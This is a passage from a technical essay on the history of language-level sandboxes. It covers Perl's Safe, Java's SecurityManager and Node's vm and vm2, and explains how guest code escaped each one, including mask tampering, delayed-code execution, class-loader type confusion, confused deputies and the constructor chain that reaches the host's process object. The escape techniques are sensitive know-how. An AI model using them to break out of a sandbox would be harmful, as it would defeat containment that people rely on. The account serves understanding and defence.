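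A subtler problem arises when the guest calls a shared function. Perl still treats the guest's package as `main`, so any name the function looks up while running may resolve in the guest's namespace. In the documentation's example, a function in package `pkg` compiles and runs a line that sets `$foo`. Normally the line changes `$pkg::foo`, but when the guest calls the function, the line changes a variable of the same name inside the compartment, where the guest can control it.

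Perl's Socket module had a function that compiled code in this way when a program first used certain network features. A host's author could therefore expose the host by sharing a function from a standard module without knowing how that module worked. The documentation calls this "potentially a serious problem", and Safe doesn't prevent it. To be sure a function is safe to share, the author must read it and everything it calls.

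### A mask that the guest could change

*Security-Hole in module Safe.pm* (Jurenda, 2002) described a similar hole in Safe on 4 October 2002, three months after Jacobs reported that guest code in rexec could delete its own table of built-ins. A Perl subroutine receives its arguments in `@_` as aliases, so assigning to an element of `@_` changes the caller's variable. Guest code could see the arguments of Safe's own internal call, including the compartment's operator mask.

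A guest could therefore overwrite its own mask. This didn't affect the current run. But the next time the host called `reval` on the same compartment, Safe used the altered mask and the guest could do anything. Jurenda called this "one-time safeness". OpenPKG, a software packaging project, noted in its advisory that programs that used each compartment only once were unaffected. The flaw was catalogued as CVE-2002-1323.

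Jurenda suggested passing the guest a temporary copy of the mask. Garcia-Suarez preferred to empty `@_` before compiling the guest's code, and made that change the same day. He then found and fixed the same flaw in `rdo`, the method that runs a file in a compartment. He also reported trying various ways to break the Opcode module without success.

The following year, a bug report described another leak, in which Safe's `reval` exposed the values of local variables. Dave Mitchell supplied a patch, according to the change log on MetaCPAN (2010). Safe now compiles guest code inside a separate function, where the only local variable the code can see is the one that holds its own text.

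The 2002 flaw, like the deleted-table flaw in rexec, violated Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamper-proof. It was easier to fix permanently because Python programs need their table of built-in functions while they run, whereas a Perl guest never needs access to its mask, so Safe could put the mask out of the guest's reach.

### Guest code that runs after the compartment closes

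Safe's design assumes that guest code runs only while its compartment is active. When `reval` returns, Perl goes back to the host's namespace and stops applying the mask. In version 2.19, from August 2009, `reval` gave the guest's result to the host unchanged. That is harmless if the result is a number, but Perl values can also contain code, and in 2010 Safe's developers closed two ways for such code to run later without restrictions.

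CVE-2010-1447 concerned subroutine references, values through which a program can call a function. A host might ask the guest for a filtering rule, receive a subroutine, and later call it on each record. The compiler has already checked the subroutine's operators, so it cannot contain `system` if the mask forbade it. But Garcia-Suarez points out that the subroutine now runs with access to the host's namespace, and that any further code it compiles can use every operator.

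The default mask makes the second of these routes harder, because a subroutine compiled under it cannot contain `eval` of a string. The first route is still open, because the guest's subroutine can look up one of the host's functions by name while it runs. If that function opens files or starts programs for its callers, the guest can use it to do so.

A host could avoid this by never calling a subroutine that came from a guest. CVE-2010-1168, which Nick Cleaton discovered, was much harder to avoid because Perl calls some methods of an object implicitly. If an object's package defines `DESTROY`, Perl calls it when the program drops its last reference to the object. Perl calls `AUTOLOAD` when a program uses a method that the package doesn't define. A package can also overload operators, so that adding the object to a number or converting it to text runs one of the package's functions.

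A guest could define a method such as `DESTROY` and return an object that had it. Lieskovsky (2010) explains in *CVE-2010-1168 perl Safe* that the method could run unrestricted when the host accessed or destroyed the object. Even if the host ignored the object, it would eventually discard it, and Perl would then call `DESTROY`. The guest needed little more than `bless` and subroutine definitions, both of which the default mask allows.

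Neither attack required a forbidden operator in the guest's compiled code. An auditor could have classified every operator correctly and still missed both attacks, because the mask had already checked the code before they began. Safe did not provide complete mediation because it controlled the code it was running but could not control when the host, or Perl itself, would run that code again.

### How Safe 2.25 and 2.27 changed what the host receives

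To deal with implicit method calls, Safe removes every `DESTROY`, `AUTOLOAD` and overloaded operator from the compartment's packages after a run in which the guest has defined subroutines. Version 2.24 introduced a cleaning step on 6 March 2010, and version 2.25 completed the fix the next day. The removal also affects legitimate guests, since an object that overloads addition loses that behaviour once the run ends.

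The cleaning covers only methods that Perl calls automatically. Ordinary methods stay in the guest's packages, and Safe does not wrap them. If the host calls a method named `total` on an object it received from the guest, the guest's `total` runs outside the compartment. The host's author has to treat such a call as running untrusted code, although it looks like any other method call.

For subroutine references, Bunce wrote a method that replaces the guest's subroutine with a wrapper. When the host calls it, the wrapper restores the compartment's namespace and mask, calls the guest's subroutine, and then lifts both. The mask still has no effect on operators that Perl has already compiled, but it applies to any code that the guest's subroutine tries to compile.

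Safe 2.20, released in December 2009, had introduced an earlier version of this protection to fix an unrelated bug that stopped sorting from working properly in a compartment on Perl built with thread support. The fix wrapped returned subroutines, which also closed the security hole on those builds. This seems to be why the advisory on Openwall (2010) excludes versions 2.20 to 2.23 on threaded Perl from its list of vulnerable versions.

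The wrapping then caused failures in PostgreSQL, a database that ran stored functions through Safe. In PostgreSQL's *New PL/Perl failure with Safe 2.2x due to recursion (8.x & 9.0)* (2010), Bunce announced in February a fix that would leave security no better or worse than before version 2.20. He explained in the same discussion that version 2.24 would stop wrapping subroutines by default, and hosts that wanted the protection would have to call a method for it. The protection stayed off by default for nearly two months, until version 2.27, released on 29 April, wrapped returned subroutines automatically.

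Safe still wraps only the subroutines it finds in the value that the guest returns. It searches arrays and hashes (tables of named values), however deeply nested, but not globs, Perl's entries for everything that shares one name. In the code that handles hashes, a developer has left a comment asking about globs. `reval` also doesn't search the variables that the host has shared, so if the guest leaves a subroutine in one of them, the host has to wrap it before calling it.

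Signal handlers are another form of delayed code. A signal is a message from the operating system, such as an alarm, and a program can name a function for Perl to call when one arrives. If a guest installed a handler, its code could have run after `reval` returned. According to Perl's change log, version 2.35 made Perl undo the guest's changes to the table of handlers at the end of the run.

In 2014, version 2.38 fixed a hole in the other half of the design that had let guest code replace packages outside its own namespace. Perl's developers recorded it as a critical bug. The fix was in Opcode, the module that Garcia-Suarez had been unable to break twelve years earlier, which supports Anderson's distrust of attack exercises.

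### What the documentation now promises

In 2010, software distributors still treated an escape from Safe as an ordinary vulnerability. Red Hat issued updates for three versions of its Linux distribution, and the two flaws had an agreed disclosure date of 17 May. An advisory on Openwall listed eleven packages from CPAN, Perl's public archive of modules, that depended on Safe, including a game and a workflow system. Bunce and Dunstan's *Abandon the use of Perl's Safe.pm to enforce restrictions* reports that PostgreSQL also replaced Safe in May, with a mask on its whole Perl interpreter.

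Beattie's early documentation had no warning against hostile code. Later editions disclaimed any warranty that the software was suitable for security purposes. The current documentation of both Safe and Opcode warns that the module is not "an effective sandbox for evaluating untrusted code" and tells readers who are in any doubt not to use it.

Perl's security policy excludes escapes from Safe on the grounds that Perl's parser, the part that reads source text, was never designed to evaluate untrusted code. The parser must read a guest's code before the mask can reject anything, so a flaw in the parser could let the guest attack the interpreter first. The policy also excludes a long-standing class of memory errors that occur when code changes a value while Perl is still using it. Examples generally assume that an attacker can supply Perl code, as a guest can. An operator mask offers no general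 protection against these errors, because a permitted operator may contain the faulty code.

Safe's documentation has never claimed that the module controls how much memory or processor time a guest uses. It lists both as risks, along with copying private information out of the system and changing settings, such as the current directory, that affect the whole process. Opcode puts loops and string repetition in separate groups because they make it easy to exhaust the processor or memory, but the default set includes both groups. Removing them takes away much of what makes Perl useful, and Opcode's documentation calls this a "very heavy handed" way of preventing memory attacks.

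Removing them would not be enough. The Opcode documentation says that an attack on memory may still be possible with the core operators alone, and a note beside the operators for calling subroutines raises the possibility that a guest could loop by having a subroutine call itself. Pattern matching is also a core operator, and under its security policy, Perl does not guarantee that a regular expression will finish in any particular time or leave any memory free. The Opcode documentation says that Perl will probably gain a specific memory limit "in the near future", but the security policy says that the interpreter will not stop an attacker from using up all available memory, so a host that needs a limit has to set it outside Perl.

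## Checking who is calling: Java's SecurityManager

Java's designers let guest code name dangerous classes and compile calls to them, but put a check inside the library methods that perform the dangerous operations. When a program tried to open a file, Java's file class first called the SecurityManager, an object that could examine the call stack (the chain of method calls that had led to the request) and refuse the request if it found untrusted code there.

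This avoided a problem in each of the earlier sandboxes. A Python guest that recovered the hidden `open` function could use it freely, but a Java guest that reached the file class still had to pass the check. A Perl subroutine that the host called after its compartment had closed could use the host's functions without restriction, but a Java method kept its class's restrictions no matter who called it or when.

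### The applet sandbox of Java 1.0

Sun Microsystems released Java in mid-1995 as part of its HotJava web browser, and Netscape soon announced that it would build Java into Navigator 2.0. Anyone who opened a web page might then be running a stranger's applet. The first sandbox tightly restricted applets but let programs on the local disk do anything. In Netscape's browser, an applet could not access files and could open network connections only to the server it came from.

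Oracle's *Java SE Platform Security Architecture* describes the parts of the runtime that enforced this division, including the bytecode verifier. Browsers downloaded applets as bytecode, the instructions that Java compilers produce for the runtime. An attacker could write bytecode without a compiler, so before an applet ran, the verifier had to confirm that its bytecode obeyed Java's rules, for instance that it never treated a number as a reference to an object.

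Class loaders fetched code and decided which class a name referred to. Each source of applets had its own set of names. According to the documentation of the time, a loader always looked among Java's own classes first, so an applet could not replace the file class with its own version.

The SecurityManager decided which accesses to allow. A class that had come through a class loader was marked as remote code, and even in this first version, the SecurityManager could tell whether such a class was on the call stack and how far down it was.

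All of this ran in the same process as the applet. A private field of the class `System` held the SecurityManager, and guest code that set this field to null would switch off every check. Only Java's type rules, which govern what a program may do with each kind of object, prevented this. *Java Security* (Dean, Felten and Wallach, 1996) accepted that the SecurityManager should be tamper-proof if the type system was sound. The paper also noted the advantage that calls between an applet and the browser needed no switch between processes. A later paper, *Extensible Security Architectures for Java* by Wallach, Balfanz and colleagues, said that software protection could perform significantly better than hardware protection, the opposite of what Anderson had expected in 1972.

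### How the first version failed

Dean and colleagues, who worked at Princeton University, examined HotJava and Netscape's browser within a year of Java's release and broke both.

The browser was supposed to let an applet connect only to its own server. The check ran as written, but it relied on network addresses that an attacker could supply. The browser looked up the addresses of the applet's server and of the machine the applet named, and allowed the connection if the two lists had an address in common. An attacker's applet could give a name whose addresses came from the attacker's own name server, which replied with both the address of the applet's origin and that of the machine to attack. The lists then overlapped, so the applet could connect to any machine, including one behind a company's firewall. Researchers built an applet that used such a connection to run Unix commands through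 an old hole in a mail program.

Another attack broke the type system. An applet with its own class loader could control which class each name referred to, so Java tried to stop applets from creating one. The class loader's constructor, the code that sets up a new object, raised an error if an applet was calling it. The Java language requires a subclass to call that constructor first and does not let it catch the error, but the bytecode verifier did not enforce this rule. An applet written directly in bytecode could catch the error and keep the class loader, which still worked because the constructor had nothing left to set up.

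Suppose two classes, A and B, both refer to a class named C. The attacker's loader can give each of them a different version of C. If a field is private in A's version but public in B's, B can change that field in an object that A creates and passes to it. This is called type confusion, because the runtime applies the rules for one type to an object of another. An applet could use it to change the SecurityManager's private variables, including the one that recorded where a class had come from.

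The same paper describes an attack by David Hopwood, who found that a package name beginning with a slash made the runtime load code from any path on the local disk. The runtime treated that code as trusted because it was local. Netscape's browser cached downloaded data on the disk, so an applet could download a file as data and then load it as trusted code if it could work out the file's name. Rigo's forged compiled file exploited a similar mistake in Python's import system.

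Early Java software was also vulnerable to memory corruption because parts of it were written in C, which is not memory-safe. HotJava and the alpha release of the Java Development Kit (JDK) copied text into fixed-size buffers without checking its length, so a long enough string could overwrite the stack and make the process run the attacker's instructions. Java's type rules and the SecurityManager would not apply to these instructions. Sun fixed the copying in the runtime before version 1.0 but overlooked it in the bytecode disassembler.

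Dean and colleagues judged the SecurityManager against the three conditions for a reference monitor and found it weak on all three. The attack on class loaders showed that it was not tamper-proof. Nobody could verify it, because Java had no precisely defined semantics. It was also not always invoked, because library programmers had to remember to call it, and if they forgot, the operation went ahead. In HotJava, for example, the methods for reading environment variables and accepting incoming network connections had no check.

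The researchers also recalled a case from Anderson's report in which a team tried to build a secure subset of Fortran. The attempt failed because the team had not considered all the consequences of one construct, the assigned `GOTO`.

### Permissions for each body of code

Java 1.1 let developers sign applets. If the user's system trusted the signing key, the applet received the same access as local code. Access was still all or nothing, and local code could do more with each release. The OpenJDK proposal *JEP 411* (2021) explains that version 1.1 gave trusted code access to databases, remote objects and reflection. Java's designers no longer wanted all local code to have all this access by default.

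Java 1.2 replaced the two fixed levels of trust with a policy that administrators could edit. *Implementing Protection Domains in the Java Development Kit 1.2* (Gong and Schemers, 1998) describes the new design. The policy identifies code by the address it came from and the keys that signed it, and lists the permissions for that code. In the paper's example, code from one web address may read and write files in `/tmp` and connect to machines at `sun.com`. Code signed with a certain key and loaded from a directory on the local disk may also delete files in its owner's home directory.

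When the runtime loads a class, it permanently assigns the class to one protection domain, which holds the permissions the policy grants. Java's own library belongs to the system domain, which has every permission.

The runtime must also decide whether a permission in the domain covers a particular request. Each type of permission has an `implies` method for this. Permission to read everything in `/tmp` implies permission to read `/tmp/x.txt`, but not `/usr/bin`. The runtime always calls this method on the granted permission and passes it the requested one, never the reverse, because the requested permission's code may come from the program asking for access. Safelite lacked this precaution, so guest code could supply a string whose own equality method determined whether it was equal to `'r'`.

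Guest code cannot gain access by creating permission objects, because the runtime grants access based only on the permissions it keeps with each domain.

### Stack inspection on a four-frame stack

Most requests involve code from several domains. A guest that reads a file calls Java's file class, which belongs to the system domain and has every permission. If the runtime checked only the file class's permissions, it would allow every request. Before version 1.2, code that made an access decision had to identify its caller itself. Gong and Schemers considered this fragile because the decision often also depends on the caller's caller, and so on.

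The new version automated the search with stack inspection. By default, a request succeeds only if every method on the call stack belongs to a domain with the necessary permission. According to Securing Java's *New Security Mechanisms in Sun's Java 2*, Netscape and Microsoft each had their own version of stack inspection.

Suppose a guest program draws a chart. The guest calls a charting library, which calls the font loader in Java's library, which calls the file class to read a font file. The stack now has four frames, and the runtime examines the newest first.

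| Order of checking | Code in the frame | Its permissions | Default result | Result if the font loader raises its privileges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Java's file class | All | Passes | Passes |
| 2 | Java's font loader | All | Passes | Passes, and the check ends |
| 3 | Charting library | Read font files, read chart templates | Passes | Not examined |
| 4 | Guest's report program | Connect to its own server | Fails | Not examined |

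By default, the request fails at the fourth frame and the runtime raises an error. The effective permissions at that moment are the intersection of the permissions in all four frames:

all ∩ all ∩ {read fonts, read templates} ∩ {connect to own server} = ∅

The result is the empty set. It doesn't include even the guest's permission to connect to its own server, because the charting library doesn't have that permission. If the charting library tried to fetch data from that server for the guest, the runtime would block the connection, even though the guest could make it directly.

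The rule also applies when more privileged code calls a guest. When Java's window system calls a guest's method to draw on the screen, the guest's frame is on the stack, so the guest doesn't gain the window system's permissions. Perl's Safe had no equivalent protection when a host called a guest's ordinary method.

A new thread runs alongside the one that started it but begins with an empty stack, so guest code could use one to evade the checks. To prevent this, the runtime saves the parent thread's history when the guest creates a thread and includes it in later checks. Sun's engineers chose to compute the effective permissions only when a library method triggered a check, rather than update them whenever a call crossed into another domain. They did this because programs call methods far more often than they request access to resources.

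### Why trusted code had to raise its privileges

The default rule is too strict for a library that needs resources its callers aren't allowed to use. For example, displaying text requires font files, but a guest that is allowed to display text has no reason to read those files directly. The library can wrap the code that reads the file in a call to `doPrivileged`. (Gong and Schemers describe an earlier form, a pair of methods that marked the beginning and end of the privileged code.) When the stack check reaches the method that called `doPrivileged`, it checks that method's permissions and then stops. In the table's last column, the effective permissions are the intersection of the first two frames' permissions. Both frames have all permissions, so the library can read the font.

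The runtime checks a frame's permissions before it considers whether the frame has raised its privileges, so a guest that calls `doPrivileged` still fails the check. `doPrivileged` lets code use its own permissions even when its callers lack them, but it cannot give the code new ones. The check also covers every frame newer than the call, so if the library calls a guest's method from inside the privileged code, that method remains restricted.

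Mullan and Buckley give a less obvious example in *JEP 486*, the proposal that later disabled the SecurityManager. A program without permission to read files may still ask for the current date and time. Java's library must then raise its privileges, because it has to read its time-zone database from a file.

This is safe because the caller cannot choose the file. A font loader that accepted a path from its caller and opened it with raised privileges would let the guest read any file on the disk. Security researchers call such a loader a confused deputy, meaning trusted code that an untrusted caller manipulates into using its authority on the caller's behalf. The stack check cannot detect this mistake because the programmer, by calling `doPrivileged`, has declared this use of the loader's authority safe for any caller, and the runtime cannot verify that.

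A privileged method that is harmless alone may also be dangerous in combination with others. According to OpenJDK, some permissions let code perform a series of individually safe operations whose combined effect should have required a more powerful permission.

### What 61 exploits had in common

By the early 2010s, attackers were exploiting Java on a large scale. Fraunhofer IEM, a German research institute, calls it the number one attack vector for cyber criminals in 2013 and 2014. Security Explorations (2016), a security research company, told a Java conference that attackers liked Java because it ran on 1.1 billion desktop computers across many operating systems. Exploits were also reliable because they did not depend on corrupting memory.

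*An In-Depth Study of More Than Ten Years of Java Exploitation* (Holzinger, Triller and colleagues, 2016) is the most systematic account of these attacks. The researchers collected 87 exploits from public databases, attack toolkits and researchers' websites. The vulnerabilities with catalogue numbers dated from 2003 to 2013. The team ran each exploit in an isolated environment, usually by installing the default SecurityManager and checking afterwards whether it was still in place. They discarded exploits that did not work, merged duplicates and cut the rest down to the essential code, which left 61. Fifty-six of those bypassed the sandbox completely, three disclosed information, and two made the system unavailable.

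The researchers then split each exploit into steps by what each step achieved, such as loading a forbidden class, and grouped the steps into nine weaknesses. Most exploits used more than one weakness.

| Weakness | Exploits using it, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Using restricted library classes | 32 |
| Loading classes that should be out of reach | 31 |
| Defining a new class with full privileges | 31 |
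| Reaching hidden methods and fields by reflection | 28 |
| Confused deputies | 22 |
| Library methods that consider only their immediate caller | 22 |
| Method handles, a newer alternative to reflection | 21 |
| Serialization flaws and type confusion | 9 |
| Running code with raised privileges | 7 |

Mistakes with `doPrivileged` account for a small part of this. Only four exploits abused library classes that explicitly raised their privileges, all in IBM's version of Java. These classes called any method the guest named, with arguments the guest chose.

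More than twenty exploits used confused deputies that had never called `doPrivileged`. They worked because some library methods relied on their immediate caller instead of inspecting the whole stack. `Class.forName`, for example, loads a class by name using its immediate caller's class loader. Another method lists a class's hidden methods and skips its permission check if its immediate caller is trusted. If a guest could get any trusted class to make the call for it, the call was treated as that class's own. Gong and Schemers had identified this danger in 1998, when they wrote that knowing the immediate caller was often not enough.

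In nine exploits, such a class was vulnerable because of the same mistake about static methods. Java's reflection system represents a method as an object, which a program can invoke by supplying a target object and the arguments. Several trusted classes accepted a method from their caller and invoked it with themselves as the target. This should block another class's instance methods, which don't work on that target, but it doesn't block static methods. Static methods belong to a class as a whole and have no target, so Java ignores the one supplied. The guest could therefore pass in any static method, including `Class.forName`, and the trusted class would call it.

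In CVE-2012-5088, the guest obtained a method handle for `Class.forName` and had a standard library method invoke it. Java is supposed to skip such intermediaries when it determines the immediate caller, but it treated this one as the caller. Because the intermediary belonged to Java's library, Java loaded whatever class the guest named. In CVE-2013-0431, a class in Java's management library had a public method that loaded any class for any caller, so the guest needed no such intermediary.

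### Restricted classes and the return of hidden names

Attackers wanted to load arbitrary classes because some classes in Java's library gave dangerous powers to any code that could use them. One of these, `sun.misc.Unsafe`, lets a program perform low-level operations, including defining a new class with every permission. Java kept such classes in restricted packages, and guest code needed special permission to load them. But once guest code had an object of a restricted class, it could usually use that object without further checks.

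Java was therefore protecting these classes much as rexec protected `open`, by keeping the guest from reaching them. More than half the exploits used at least one restricted class. Java's maintainers responded by increasing the number of restricted packages from four in the first release of Java 7 to 47 in a 2016 release of Java 8. Holzinger and colleagues considered this growth a dangerous trend and would have preferred permission checks in the classes themselves.

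One exploit in the study shows that a permission check helps little once a guest can access private fields. Objects of Java's `Statement` class store a method call to carry out later. A guest could create one that stored a call to remove the SecurityManager, because the object also stored the guest's limited permissions and the call would fail under them. The guest then used one flaw to load the restricted class `SunToolkit` and another to call one of its public methods, which made private fields accessible. The guest used this access to replace the stored permissions with a full set, and the call then succeeded in removing the SecurityManager.

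Type confusion also still worked, but only four of the 61 exploits used it. In two of them, the attacker wrote a copy of a library class with its private fields declared public, then got Java to treat one class as the other, as the Princeton researchers had done in 1996.

Five more exploits used serialization, which turns objects into data that a program can store or send. In CVE-2013-1489, the attacker changed a library object's private fields on a machine without a sandbox, then sent the object to the victim as data. The guest only had to turn the data back into an object. Java's checks controlled what the guest could do to an object inside the sandbox but did not detect the changes the attacker had made outside it.

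Three more exploits defeated stack inspection directly, by running their instructions when no guest code was on the stack. In a technique called trusted method chaining, the guest set up a thread so that a trusted class would later evaluate a script the guest had written. The stack contained only library classes, so every check passed. Perl's Safe had a similar weakness, since a guest's code could run after its compartment had closed. Java tied restrictions to the guest's classes, which fails if the guest can supply instructions as data for trusted code to carry out. Martín Abadi and Cédric Fournet had proposed in 2003 that checks should also consider methods that had already finished, but Java did not adopt this.

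The figures cover only public exploits, and 52 of the original 87 came from Security Explorations, so the sample leans towards the kind of flaw that company looked for. It also does not measure how often criminals used each technique. Memory corruption in native code may not have been rare, even though none of the nine weaknesses is of that kind.

The researchers estimated that fixing one design decision, which was to have some methods consider only their immediate caller, would have stopped 22 of the 61 exploits in the sample. Another 28 each needed only one flaw. These flaws were of various types in unrelated components, and the researchers thought they would be hard to prevent systematically.

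According to the study, vendors often closed the hole an attacker had used without fixing the underlying problem, and attackers then replaced that part of the exploit with something similar. With minor changes, the exploit for a flaw reported in Java 7 in 2013 still worked on a 2016 release of Java 8.

### Why Java's maintainers retired it

In 2021, OpenJDK's *JEP 411* proposed removing the SecurityManager, mainly because its original use had disappeared, few people had adopted it for anything else, and it took a lot of work to maintain. The proposal did not argue that attackers had broken the sandbox too often.

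The SecurityManager was originally used for applets. In 2018, Oracle's version of Java dropped the browser plugin that ran them, and OpenJDK marked the applet API for removal in Java 17. The SecurityManager's second purpose remained: limiting the damage from bugs in trusted code on servers and desktops. OpenJDK found that few applications or frameworks used it this way, and attributed this to its design.

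The policy had no way to deny one thing and allow the rest, so a developer who wanted to restrict only which files a program could read had to list every permission the program and its libraries needed. A missing entry would cause an error.

The intersection rule made this worse. In the four-frame example, the charting library needs permission to read fonts and chart templates. Unless the library uses `doPrivileged`, all code that calls it needs those permissions too, so an application accumulates permissions it doesn't itself use. OpenJDK writes that developers often gave up and granted their code every permission. The checks also slowed programs down, and the SecurityManager was off by default for programs started from the command line.

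Java's maintainers had to support the SecurityManager because any user might switch it on. Mullan and Buckley count over 1,000 methods that had to check permissions and over 1,200 that had to raise their privileges. The developers reviewed every change to these methods and had to consider the SecurityManager whenever they designed a new feature. About 4,000 tests covered it. OpenJDK thought that this kind of access control might have been feasible for Java 1.0, which had only eight packages in its core library.

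These numbers also help explain the exploits, although neither proposal makes the connection. Anderson wanted a reference monitor small enough for people to analyse completely. In Java, a missing check in any of the first thousand methods could leave a resource open, and a careless argument in any of the other 1,200 could create a confused deputy. Dean and colleagues had already observed in 1996 that large, scattered parts of the system had to work together to maintain security.

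When OpenJDK referred to the SecurityManager's "lack of efficacy against malicious intent", it meant threats that the mechanism had never addressed. The SecurityManager could not prevent 19 of the 25 most dangerous kinds of software flaw on a 2020 industry list, or stop attacks that exploit the way processors run instructions ahead of time. Most modern attacks on Java programs send malicious data, such as a crafted XML document, to code that belongs to the application's owner. The exploits may have hastened the end of applets and so contributed indirectly to the SecurityManager's retirement, but the proposals do not give this as a reason.

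The maintainers disabled the SecurityManager in stages. Java 17 printed a warning when a program enabled it. Java 18 stopped programs from installing one while running unless the user had allowed it. Java 24, released in 2025, disabled it permanently, and Java now fails to start if the command line includes an option to enable it.

The programming interface remains for now, so that the maintainers of the few libraries and applications that still use it have time to change their code. According to OpenJDK's *Implement JEP 486*, `doPrivileged` runs the code it receives, as it always did when no SecurityManager was active, and the SecurityManager's own check methods refuse every request. Mullan and Buckley considered making these methods approve every request, but a program that still relied on them would then have run unprotected without any warning.

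Oracle's *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled* recommends containers, virtual machines and operating system restrictions as replacements. Some programs had used the SecurityManager only to intercept particular calls, most often to stop a plugin from shutting down the application. For these, the document includes an example agent, a program that can rewrite other Java code as the runtime loads it. The agent replaces each call to the shutdown method with an error.

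### Elasticsearch and the users who lost a defence

Mullan and Buckley report "hardly any discussion" of the warnings that Java 17 introduced and conclude that the SecurityManager is almost completely irrelevant to current Java developers. They add that several projects, including the web server Tomcat, have since removed support for it. This evidence is weaker than it looks because projects had little choice but to remove support for a feature that OpenJDK had announced it would delete, and because the maintainer of PL/Java, which runs Java functions inside the PostgreSQL database, did object.

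Counting applications can also understate how many people depended on the SecurityManager. The search engine Elasticsearch, one of the few applications that *JEP 411* names as a user, enabled it by default in every installation. Elastic's *Breaking changes in 6.2* says Elasticsearch used it to limit the effect of exploits in Java, third-party libraries and Elasticsearch itself, and to sandbox untrusted plugins. Version 6.2 would not run in production under a policy that granted every permission, a shortcut OpenJDK had seen many developers take.

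Elasticsearch also let users write scripts in languages such as Groovy, which can do anything that Java can, including writing files and opening network connections. Elastic's *Scripting and the Java Security Manager* describes restricting permissions as particularly important for these languages. According to the slides of a talk titled *Elasticsearch*, Elastic supplemented the standard mechanism with a special marker permission that prevented scripts from raising their privileges.

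The out-of-process tools that OpenJDK recommends do not fully replace this arrangement. A container can stop Elasticsearch as a whole from reading a file outside its data directory, but it cannot let the search engine read a file and deny it to a plugin, because both run in one process. Elastic could have moved plugins and scripts into separate processes, but every exchange with the search engine would then have crossed a process boundary.

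Elasticsearch's experience also supports some of OpenJDK's complaints. In *Customize Java security manager settings (provide ability to turn it off)*, a developer writing a login plugin for Elasticsearch 5.1 asked for a way to disable the SecurityManager. The plugin used a caching library whose background threads lacked the necessary permissions. The developer could wrap the plugin's code in `doPrivileged` but could not change the library.

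Recent versions of Elasticsearch have their own permission system, called entitlements. Elastic's *Entitlements* describes one that a plugin needs before it may create threads or change their properties, and advises plugin authors to use Elasticsearch's existing threads instead. In the forum thread *Disable entitlement by default in elastic 8.17*, a user who still relied on "the legacy Security Manager" asked how to turn entitlements off and learned that version 8.17 did not have them yet. The user had linked to a proposed Elasticsearch change titled "Dynamic entitlement agent". The title suggests that Elasticsearch uses an agent to add checks to existing code, much as Oracle's example does to block shutdown.

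Such checks no longer depend on Java's maintainers, but Elastic must decide which methods need them and update the list as Java changes. Mullan and Buckley warn that truly malicious code had "innumerable ways" around the SecurityManager's interception of calls when it was used without a security policy. If the same is true of interception by an agent, entitlements should work better against a flawed plugin than against a hostile one.

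Administrators still have to work out what each component needs. In *ES 8.19.5 encountered a NotEntitledException when attach to the ES process*, a user had written a policy file for a diagnostic tool and tried to attach the tool to Elasticsearch, but Elasticsearch refused to let the tool read one of its own files. The error message gave the class, operation and path but listed the component as unknown. The user also tried and failed to switch off the checks, and another participant replied that Elasticsearch did not support attaching such tools.

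## Giving guest code its own global objects: Node's vm module and vm2

Node.js runs JavaScript outside the browser, and its vm module gives guest code a fresh set of global variables and built-in objects. The guest starts without the functions for opening files or network connections, as a rexec guest did, and vm, unlike Java's SecurityManager, does not check who is opening them. The guest can usually recover the missing functions through an object that belongs to the host. vm2, a separate library that Patrik Simek began in about 2014, tried to block those routes by wrapping every object that passed between guest and host.

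### What a V8 context separates

V8, the JavaScript engine in Node.js and Chrome, can run code in several contexts within one process. Each context has its own global object, whose properties are the program's global variables, and its own copies of built-in objects such as `Object`, `Array` and `Function`.

In an example from Node.js, the host has a variable `x` set to 1 and creates a context in which `x` is 2. Code in that context adds 40 to `x` and creates a variable `y`. Afterwards, the context's `x` is 42, the host's `x` is still 1, and the host has no `y`. A new context also lacks what Node.js adds to the language, including `require`, which loads modules, and `process`, an object that represents the running program and gives access to much of the rest of Node.js.

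The separation stops there, because guest and host run in the same process and share one heap, the area of memory where V8 keeps objects. If the host puts an object into the context, both sides use the same object, and the guest can follow any reference that leads from it.

### How one host object leads back to the host

Suppose the host gives the guest a harmless object that holds a customer's name.

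1. Most JavaScript objects inherit a `constructor` property from a shared object called a prototype. It leads to the function that creates objects of their kind. The host created this object, so that function is the host's `Object`.
2. `Object` is itself a function, and its own `constructor` property leads to the host's `Function`.
3. `Function` turns text into a new function. A function made by the host's `Function` looks up global names in the host's context, where `process` exists.
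4. Through `process`, the guest can load the module that starts other programs, or end the host's process.

Guest code can reach the host even when the host shares nothing deliberately. To create a context, the host supplies an object whose properties become the guest's global variables, and that object normally comes from the host's own environment. vm2's documentation shows a single line of guest code that uses this object to shut down the program running it. The host can remove this route by supplying an object with no prototype, but the next ordinary object or function it shares will reopen it.

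None of this is a flaw in vm by its developers' standards. Rexec's documentation promised confinement, but the Node.js documentation states that vm "is not a security mechanism". Older editions that called the guest's global object a "sandbox" included the same statement, and one explained that the word meant only a separate context and "does not confer any security guarantees".

Developers used vm as a security boundary anyway, and the module's name and that vocabulary probably encouraged them. The W3Schools tutorial *Node.js VM Module* lists "Running untrusted code safely in a sandbox" as the first use, then warns below the list that vm is not a completely secure sandbox.

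### vm2's membrane

vm2 was offered for the purpose that Node's developers had ruled out. Simek wrote in 2023 that he had wanted a way to run untrusted code in Node.js without losing the speed of a single process. He used proxies, then a new feature of JavaScript. A proxy stands in for another object and runs a function, called a trap, whenever a program reads one of its properties, assigns to it, calls it or does almost anything else with it.

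vm2 runs the guest in a context made by Node's vm module and puts proxies between the two sides. Such a layer is called a membrane, and vm2's developers call theirs the bridge. When the host passes an object to the guest, the guest receives a proxy. If it reads a property that holds another object, the trap wraps that object as well. If it calls a host function, the trap wraps the guest's arguments before the host sees them and wraps the result on its way back.

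The host needs proxies for the guest's objects because it may pass host objects as arguments when calling their methods. Without these proxies, the methods would receive the raw host objects.

The membrane also has to keep programs working. According to tests in vm2's documentation, a host object that enters the sandbox and comes back out is still the same object, because the bridge removes the wrapper when a value returns to its own side. Inside the sandbox, the object appears to inherit from the guest's `Object`, so a guest that follows `constructor` twice reaches its own `Function`. That function creates code in the guest's context, where there is no `process`, so the line that shuts down a host using plain vm produces an error in vm2.

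A working membrane still lets the guest use whatever the host shares. In another of vm2's examples, the host shares an object with a function `add`, and the guest replaces the function with one that subtracts. When the host then calls `add` on 1 and 1, it gets 0. vm2's `freeze` method makes shared objects read-only. Objects the guest returns are also risky, because even logging one can run guest code again, outside any time limit. The documentation recommends discarding any result that is not a simple value such as a number.

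### Values that do not pass through a proxy

A trap runs when a program operates on a proxy, but JavaScript can pass a host object to the guest without any such operation. vm2 needs separate protection for each way this can happen.

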